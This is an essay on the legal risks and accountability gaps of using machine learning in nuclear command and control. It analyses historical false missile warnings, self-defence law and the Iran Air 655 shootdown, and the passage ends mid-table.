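# Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control: Legal Risks and Accountability Gaps

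## How nuclear command and control works, and which law governs it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, inform the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. Computers have been part of NC3 since the Cold War. Armed forces are now introducing machine learning into NC3 or into the intelligence and planning systems around it. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as older software does.

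If a leader orders a nuclear strike because a machine wrongly reported an attack, the leader's state has used nuclear weapons against a country that had not attacked it. Lawyers would then have to ask whether the mistake excuses the state, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether the people who built or approved the software are liable. No AI system has ever caused a nuclear launch, so no court has faced these questions, and lawyers have to reason from older accidents and from rules that predate the technology.

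### Authority and equipment

American doctrine has two terms that are easy to confuse. Command and control, or NC2, is a matter of authority: the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. NC3 is the apparatus through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the first the ways and the second the means. (He is a retired lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.)

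Shanahan also describes five functions of nuclear command and control. Situation monitoring means gathering and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Planning produces the war plans, and decision-making covers the review and consultation before any use of nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out the president's decision, including a decision to stop. Force management is the daily work of assigning, training and maintaining the forces.

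The US nuclear command and control system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. Other states organise nuclear command and control differently and publish less about it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) reports that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems. Nearly all the public detail concerns the United States, and the timings that follow apply only there.

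The distinction between authority and means is of practical use to lawyers because a government can truthfully state that a person holds the authority to launch even when that person relies mostly on software to know what is happening.

### From the first detection to the launch order

A warning starts when infrared satellites detect the heat from a rising missile's plume and send the data at once to several command centres. Ground radars detect the missile only later, in mid-flight. The Department of Defense handbook divides the process into four steps. Surveillance detects and reports the event. Correlation combines the sensor reports with intelligence. In the warning step, staff use automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. Assessment is the judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, it rests partly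 on sensor data and partly on the opinion of one officer, the commander of NORAD, the joint American–Canadian warning command.

The main safeguard against a faulty sensor is called dual phenomenology. The assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so glare that fools the satellite should not appear on radar.

That reduces the number of false reports but does not eliminate them. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from United States Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, which describes three tasks: detecting an event against background noise such as aurora and solar glare, telling threatening events from harmless ones, and notifying the command centres.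 Each task has a rate of anomalous reports, which operators adjust to suit the purpose but can never bring to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders have chosen the fastest possible report and accept more false ones as a result. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is unambiguous as well as fast.

Because real attacks are so rare, even a warning system with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, while a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, it would give about a hundred false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have about a one in a hundred chance of being real, before anyone looks at other evidence. Unless its builders calibrated it against how often attacks happen, a machine-learning model's "high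 confidence" score may measure little more than how closely the data resemble the launches in its training set.

The checks must also be completed in very little time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the sequence for a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer, and his timeline is an unofficial expert estimate.

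| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and the warning centres receive the data |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their initial confidence that North America is under threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
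| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with codes |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first incoming warheads explode |

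On this account, the president hears a recommendation before the radars, the second and independent source, have confirmed the first warning. The radar data arrives while the president is already weighing a response.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ. Blair allows seven minutes at most. A companion primer on launch authority from the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch American missiles. All of them assume a flight of about thirty minutes from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, and on Blair's timeline it would then land before the president had given any order.

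Execution is quick by comparison. According to a 1975 Project RAND study, listed among the National Security Archive's declassified documents (2019), Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Lewis adds that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm proves false.

The timeline describes launch under attack, the firing of nuclear weapons after an attack has been detected but before it lands. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no rule requires a president to launch on warning, and that American forces can ride out a first strike. Bombers can take off early, and submarines at sea might survive. The Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of prompt launch say having both options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That argument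 concerns strategy, but force in self-defence must also be legally necessary. A state that could have waited half an hour and still retaliated would find it harder to show that it had to act on an unconfirmed warning, though this is an inference and no court has ruled on it.

### Where machine learning comes in

The most direct official statement came in March 2026, when Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as one of several developments that create serious risks. It may be one, but Correll named no system, and the command handles many data streams for planning, intelligence and exercises besides those that would warn of an attack. He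 was no more specific later, at the command's annual symposium. *STRATCOM* (Salem) reports that he listed AI and autonomous systems alongside the modernisation of NC3, which leaves open whether they are being built into NC3.

The analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), who had set out the opportunities and risks of nuclear AI in 2024, judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, where effort was going into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one exception they named inside NC3 was cyber defence. Their view is compatible with Correll's statement, since a command can rely on machine learning every day for analysis and still keep it mostly out of its warning and launch systems.

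Earlier accounts of AI's role in NC3 conflict more openly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of thirty specialists, states that the United States already uses "classic AI" to fuse data for early warning, is probably exploring machine learning, and may or may not be considering generative AI. Seven months after that workshop, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Much of the disagreement comes from how "AI" is defined. In the workshop summary, "classic AI" means rule-based software, which includes a good deal of old warning equipment. Participants also heard that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

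Officials confirm that US Strategic Command uses machine learning for data analysis, and outside experts report its use in cyber defence for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nobody has publicly shown that a learned model now determines what counts as an incoming missile. Other public claims about machine learning in NC3 are proposals or inferences.

Proposed uses of AI correspond to the functions of command and control. In sensing, a model could look for anomalies in early-warning data or for launchers in satellite images. In data fusion, it could merge the separate sensor feeds into one picture. Su and colleagues give the usual argument for both uses, that faster processing might leave the leader more time to decide. They also raise the usual worry, that systems with almost no real nuclear crises to learn from may produce false positives. Some participants in the federation's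 workshop doubted that leaders would gain time, because faster analysis may push everyone to decide sooner.

Fusion could also weaken dual phenomenology, though this is again an inference. The safeguard works because infrared and radar fail for different reasons. If both feeds pass through one model before an officer sees them, a fault in the model can corrupt both, and the officer may mistake the model's output for agreement between independent sensors.

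In planning, a model might draw up options or suggest new targets during a war. The workshop placed these uses among the riskier ones, and Kimball wants governments to rule them out. By contrast, Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the Pentagon should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. The suggestions for force direction are more cautious, chiefly software that checks a sender's identity or a signal's authenticity. Shanahan is most concerned about AI outside all these functions, in ordinary intelligence systems, where it can influence the information that reaches the leader, who may never learn that a model was involved.

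### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases used in discussions of control come from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene. Although these meanings are common, Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed on definitions, and that one government may use "human control" to mean a human in the loop while another uses it to mean a human on the loop.

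The phrases describe a person's relation to a particular action, so all of them can apply within a single chain of command. In Blair's sequence, the president is in the loop for the launch, but nobody is, or needs to be, in the loop when a satellite transmits its data. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a model that discards or ranks sensor reports before the duty officer sees them. American policy seems to cover these cases, because in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. The review did not list which actions are critical.

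A person can take part in a decision and still contribute little to it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can lead someone to authorise an action without properly assessing it. The standard of *meaningful human control* addresses this by requiring that the person have the time, information and power to judge. The standard is contested, and the federation's workshop found little understanding of what it comprises.

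### The law

None of the main rules mentions machine learning. They bind states and people, whatever tools those people use.

The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and customary law adds that the response must be necessary and proportionate. States have long disagreed about how early this right begins, but the disagreement hardly matters once missiles are actually in the air, because most lawyers accept that the attack has started by then. However, the Charter has no provision for a state that mistakenly believes it is under attack.

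International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how force is used once fighting begins, and it applies to aggressor and defender alike. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must direct their operations at military objectives and never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This differs from proportionality in self-defence, which applies to the response as a whole. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. The fullest statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, and Britain and France declared on ratification that the new rules it introduced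 do not cover nuclear weapons, but the core principles are also customary law and bind every state.

The duty to take precautions is of limited help against false alarms. It requires attackers to check the target of their own strike, but an officer who confirms that the target is a missile silo still does not know whether its missile has been launched. Hayes reads the law more broadly, as an obligation to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war, but the treaty text does not go that far.

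The International Court of Justice applied these rules to nuclear weapons in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly and issued on 8 July 1996. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one remains the leading judicial statement on the subject. The judges found no rule that specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive and universal prohibition. A 2017 treaty does prohibit them, but only for its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The judges held unanimously that any use must satisfy the UN Charter and comply with humanitarian law. Russia, Britain and the United States had told the Court much the same on humanitarian law.

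The judges split seven to seven on the last question of legality, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but said it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, objected to leaving open the possibility that such use could be lawful.

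A government that had acted on a false warning would surely try to use it. It would have to argue that the reported attack threatened the state's survival, which is doubtful for a large country facing a handful of warheads. It would also have to argue that a mistaken belief in such a threat is enough. The Court did not address either point.

If the strike was unlawful, the law of state responsibility determines the consequences. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, even when an official exceeds instructions, and must stop the breach and make full reparation. Attribution, which means treating conduct as the state's own, is therefore simple in the nuclear case, because a president's order is an act of the state whatever software contributed to it. It is harder to decide whether the mistake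 affects the finding of a breach.

Criminal law applies to individuals and depends more on their mental state. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact (a false belief about the circumstances) excludes liability if it negates that mental element. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, so a subordinate must have committed one. Of the nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France are parties to the Statute. An accountability gap, in which serious harm occurs and no person or state can in practice be held to account, is most likely to arise in criminal law.

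Domestic law determines who may order the use of nuclear weapons, which orders soldiers must refuse, and what checks a weapon or its software must pass first. According to the Department of Defense handbook, a president in a crisis will hear about the legal implications of nuclear use, but the entire briefing lasts one minute in Blair's timeline.

### The test scenario

In a hypothetical case, a machine-learning model in a state's early-warning system combines satellite and radar data and reports five incoming missiles with high confidence. The officers on duty have only minutes, see no sign of a malfunction and pass the report on. The president confers briefly with advisers, accepts that an attack is under way and orders nuclear retaliation against the state the model identified as the attacker. The crews authenticate the order and launch. No warheads arrive, because the other state had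 not launched any missiles.

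## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported missile attacks in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983. The alarms show how warning errors arise and how people catch them, but none of the systems used machine learning, so anything the alarms suggest about AI is an inference. In the American cases, in 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly and the fault was in the computers behind them. In the Soviet case, in 1983, the satellites' sensors registered sunlight as missile launches.

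### Simulated missiles on a live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically sent the same warning to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation that a test attack scenario had entered the live warning system by mistake. At first the operators could not tell that the data were simulated. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, thought they had acted properly in starting the procedures for a mass raid.

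Officers rejected the alarm after comparing NORAD's display with the sensor data. SAC and the Pentagon received some of that data directly, and within a minute their staff noticed details that could not occur in a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none. The infrared satellites were also working and showed no launches. Senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, and judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

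By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command plane, which left without him. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter at the time that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's memo is the better evidence, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces the 1979 false warning to test software, not to somebody loading the wrong tape, as is popularly believed. Engineers were running the software on NORAD's computers when the simulated attack moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not replicate the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not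 received the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 audit for Congress, found the whole computer upgrade late, over budget and short of what the mission required.

### A faulty circuit, 1980

The June 1980 alarms began in a part of the system that existed to make it more reliable. NORAD sent a continuous stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the alarms to a faulty integrated circuit in the device that assembled the messages. It replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random. (Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater were senators investigating for the Armed Services Committee.)

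At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the count jumped to 200, and that six minutes after the first false display SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

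SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear because their data arrived by a different route. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its rules required even for ambiguous data. The duty officers soon concluded that the attack was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the displays differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, as part of the standard response, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display.

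The same component had caused a six-second false display on 28 May, and it caused another false display on 6 June. Between those dates, engineers had installed a software change to recognise the error, but it missed the repeat, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD had been running the system in its 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. The diagnosis was never quite certain. In July Brown told a surprised Carter that the suspected circuit had not failed again in tests.

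Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated what the machines produced. GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a congressional committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since starting bomber engines is a reaction but falls far short of a launch order. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the alarm. Such a coincidence was plausible, because on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the alarm, four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise had led to a separate threat assessment conference.

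It is also unclear how far up the warnings went. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, retold in his memoirs a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of SAC's first false display. If the story is broadly right and the date is June, the White House was still hearing about thousands of missiles when the officers closest to the sensors already suspected a fault.

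After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After more false alarms in June, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might detect American alert measures and respond with their own, and an unnamed official declined to rule it out. A false alarm on one side can thus lead to real military preparations, which the other side's sensors would correctly detect.

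### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and no missiles arrived.

This episode is less well documented than the American ones. Historians have no published Soviet counterpart to Brown's memos. Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed the outline.

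Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. His training had led him to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense as an opening strike. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it, even though the computer rated its report as highly reliable. The ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because missiles from American silos would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov was not certain he was right, and thirty years later he put the odds that night at about fifty-fifty.

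Investigators blamed sunlight that reflected off high clouds, reached the satellites at an unusual angle and resembled the heat of rocket engines. Petrov did not control any weapons, and officers above him might also have rejected the warning. But he kept it from reaching Soviet leaders as a genuine one, three and a half weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations between the superpowers were very tense.

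### What a second sensor can rule out

Dual phenomenology, the use of infrared and radar as independent checks, guards against errors in either kind of sensor. Hart and Goldwater record that in October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Infrared satellites are not prone to this error because they detect burning motors, and falling debris has none.

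This protection depends on both sensors working, enough time passing for both to be able to detect the missile, and their reports reaching the decision-maker by separate routes. The separate routes mattered in the American alarms because the false data came from downstream of the sensors, not from the sensors themselves. If SAC and the Pentagon had received only NORAD's processed picture, they could not have seen that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles. The separation was still only partial, because only the satellites and a type of radar that watches for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all the command posts. All other data passed through NORAD.

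Several changes made after June 1980 strengthened the comparison of direct sensor data with NORAD's version. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare the two first. NORAD also gained a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it had never been able to see.

### What machine learning would change

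A machine-learning model would have plenty of harmless events to train on. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the American warning system prompted 3,703 routine conferences about events such as sensor changes or heat sources other than threatening missiles, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. States also test missiles regularly, so examples of real launches exist, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to use simulations to teach a model what an attack looks like. The November 1979 alarm came from a simulation of a mass raid, and a model trained on similar scenarios might well have classified it as a real attack.

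Roscini (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Westminster, makes a broader version of this point in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. The paper notes that states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and that the circumstances differed so much that data on one attack may be of little use in predicting the next. Police software that predicts crime has far more past cases to train on.

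Warning systems can also fail on inputs that nobody expected. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported an attack after receiving echoes from the moon, and in 1983 Soviet satellites gave a false warning because of an arrangement of sun and cloud that their designers had evidently not allowed for. Developers measure an AI model's accuracy on data similar to its training data. On other data, the model can be wrong and still give a high confidence score.

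Confidence scores are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the reports scored at 90% turn out to be true. Weather forecasters can check this every day. Checking attack warnings this way would require many real attacks, so a developer can at best show that the scores are calibrated on exercises. Petrov's computer attached a high reliability rating to a false report, and he overruled it partly because he knew the system was immature. An officer working with a model that has performed well for years would have less reason to overrule it, even without automation bias.

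The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 were all accidents, but an adversary, or a third party hoping to provoke a war, could try to cause one deliberately. Roscini lists ways of deceiving an AI system into reporting an attack, including corrupted training data, forged network addresses and deepfakes, and notes that machine learning is especially vulnerable to manipulation. Fooling a satellite and a radar at once would be hard, but if one model fuses both feeds, fooling that model may be enough.

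Better software might also have ended these alarms sooner. In June 1980, the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, command posts' displays disagreed, and 220 missiles were shown as having landed although no one had noticed an explosion. A program could have detected those contradictions in less than a second, before SAC's crews reached their aircraft. Sun glare is predictable because engineers know where the sun and the satellites are, and a model could learn which alignments cause false alarms. Roscini accepts that AI can process far more information than people can, and faster, without fear or anger. Human judgement was slow in some of these cases, and rejecting a false alarm early matters a great deal if the president has only a few minutes to decide.

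This argument is strong for faults of known kinds, but much of the benefit comes from simple consistency checks, which ordinary software can perform with code that engineers can inspect line by line. There is reason for caution about the rest, because the June 1980 patch was written for one particular fault and failed to catch it three days later. A fusion model would be safest if it flagged disagreement between the sensors and left their separate reports on the officer's screen. A model that resolved the disagreement and displayed only the result would hide the kind of evidence that officers used in 1979 and 1980.

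A system that readily rejects alarms could also reject a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether staff who handled erroneous data well could have coped with a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

### How much one alarm proves

The value of a second sensor can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that on any day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, that a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks, and that on a day without an attack it gives a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

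P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the prior probability of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

In 100 million such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 999 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real.

A second sensor with the same error rates, failing independently of the first, would confirm 998 of the 999 detected attacks but repeat only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 998 in 1,098, or about 91%.

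If the sensors share a weakness and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it confirms the same 998 attacks and about 50,000 false alarms. In that case, the chance that an alert from both sensors is a real attack is only about 2%, although the officer sees the same agreement as before.

| Evidence | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | about 91% |
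| Two alarms, where the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 2% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | about 1 in 100,000 |
| One alarm in a crisis, with a prior chance of attack of 1 in 100 | about 91% |
| The same crisis, with false alarms ten times as frequent | about 50% |

The fourth row roughly describes the position of the American officers in 1979 and 1980. When a working sensor that should have detected an attack detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls back almost to its level before the alarm.

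In the crisis rows, the result depends mostly on the prior probability. If leaders already believe there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that day, a single unconfirmed alarm raises that to 91%. This figure is correct if the prior is correct, but a prior in a crisis is a political judgement, possibly one made in fear. The false-alarm rate may also rise, because forces on both sides are moving and someone may be trying to deceive the sensors. Ten times as many false alarms would lower the figure to about 50%.

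None of these inputs is an estimate of a real system. The false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 days is, if anything, low. It amounts to less than one false alarm every two and a half years, whereas the United States held a threat assessment conference about every five months in 1979 and 1980. The example shows that a 91% probability can result from two independent detections or from one detection during a tense week, and an officer who sees only the percentage cannot tell which.

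### When an armed attack begins

The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks that give rise to a right of self-defence. Any nuclear strike with existing weapons would almost certainly qualify, but it is harder to determine when such an attack begins.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg set out rules on nuclear force, with a commentary, in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*. They consider an attack to be already occurring once the missile has been launched, so the victim need not wait for the explosion. They also treat the whole sequence of steps that ends in firing as part of the attack, which therefore begins when the sequence starts. Loading target data into the missile arguably counts if it belongs to the firing procedure, but work that merely keeps a missile ready for future use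 is preparation.

If the warning comes before any of this, for example from a model that infers an attack from troop movements and satellite images, the state has to rely on anticipatory self-defence, the disputed doctrine that force can be lawful against an attack that has not started. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg support the "last window of opportunity" test, under which the attacker must be clearly committed to attacking and the victim must be about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. In their example, a state that has threatened its neighbour with nuclear attack starts moving warheads from deep storage to a missile base. The neighbour may strike while the warheads are in transit if it reasonably believes that this is its only chance to stop the attack.

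Roscini sets a stricter test. If anticipatory self-defence is lawful at all, which he regards as unsettled, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He is particularly wary of a suggestion by the legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that the law should permit earlier action if AI becomes better than people at predicting attacks. He objects that this mistakes a probability for a certainty. A state could defend itself against a government that had not broken the law and might never have done so. Even if the forecast were perfect, diplomacy might still prevent the attack, and it would have more time to work if the attack were further off.

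### What necessity adds

A state may respond to an armed attack with force only if force is necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would do. This is usually easy to show when an attack is in progress, because nobody expects a state to open negotiations while it is being attacked. In the classic formula, set out by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster in 1841, the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

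Having only seven minutes to decide does not necessarily put a president in the situation Webster described, because nuclear retaliation cannot stop missiles that are already in flight. Its defensive purpose has to be preventing further attacks, since punishment is not a lawful aim of self-defence. The law also does not require a response within minutes, so a state that waits for confirmation keeps its right to respond. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg accept that a victim may need time to choose its targets and organise its forces, and Roscini says much the same about attacks that are still going on.

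The best argument against waiting for confirmation is that a country may lose the means to respond. A country with a few missiles at known sites could lose all of them in a first strike, so it could argue that the unconfirmed warning was its last window to act. A country with submarines at sea would find that argument much harder to make. Applying the "last window" test to launch under attack is an inference, because Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg developed it for attacks that have not yet begun, though they do stress the word "last".

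They also discuss unintended attacks, and think force in self-defence would probably not be necessary if a nuclear event was clearly an accident. Even if the five missiles in the test scenario had been real and correctly detected, the detection would not have shown whether the launch was deliberate. Petrov thought five was too few for a deliberate attack, and a small launch might equally be a technical accident or the act of a rogue commander.

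### Whether a machine's assessment is enough

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg judge necessity by the information reasonably available to the state when it decided, so later discoveries do not make a reasonable decision unlawful. A government that had used force in response to a false alarm would rely heavily on this argument, but it might not be enough. Roscini treats the armed attack as a separate condition that has to be established before anyone can assess the necessity of the response. He quotes the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment, which describes necessity as "strict and objective". The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 raises the question of whether a reasonable belief can satisfy the armed attack condition when no attack happened.

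Even under the more lenient standard, an unconfirmed machine assessment would be poor evidence. Roscini argues that a system reporting a 90% likelihood of attack must at least give the grounds for its conclusion. The calculation above supports him, because the same figure can rest on very different evidence. A model could in principle give some of these grounds: which sensors produced the warning, whether they could have failed together, and what prior probability it used. Roscini doubts that software could judge whether force is a reasonable last resort, since that depends on context and on comparing values that have no common measure.

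He also suggests that AI could raise the legal standard. If a state must use all the information reasonably available, then better tools for collecting and analysing information increase what it is expected to know. In the American false alarms, duty officers could find the evidence that disproved the attacks on their own displays or by telephone. A state that kept its satellite and radar reports separate, and launched without comparing them, could hardly argue that the conflicting evidence was unavailable. No court has considered what would follow if the state had chosen a system that merged the reports and hid the disagreement, but one might ask whether the information was still reasonably available, given that the state's own choice had hidden it. In the test scenario, the officers have one combined report and no sign of a malfunction, which leaves open whether the radar alone had detected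 anything.

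## Iran Air Flight 655 and a state's responsibility for a mistaken attack

On 3 July 1988, in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Few cases come closer to the test scenario, because a state used force to stop an attack that was not happening and then had to say whether it was legally responsible. However, the error on the Vincennes was the crew's, as the ship's computer had tracked the aircraft correctly, while in the test scenario people believe software that is wrong. The case is therefore better evidence of how states treat a mistaken attack than of how an AI model might fail.

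### What the computer recorded and what the crew believed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a radar to computers and can track many ships and aircraft at once. Aegis did not use machine learning and could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to infer it from the aircraft's route, height and speed, and from the code its transponder sent in reply to a radio query.

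The USS Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, twenty-seven minutes late. The airfield had both military and civilian uses, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The crew also had reason to be nervous because an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark in May 1987. Commanders had since received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

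The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport. His transponder equipment did not follow the plane automatically, so for almost ninety seconds it kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's track.

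As the plane came closer, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. The ship's account after the shooting repeated this claim.

| | Aegis data at launch | The crew's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
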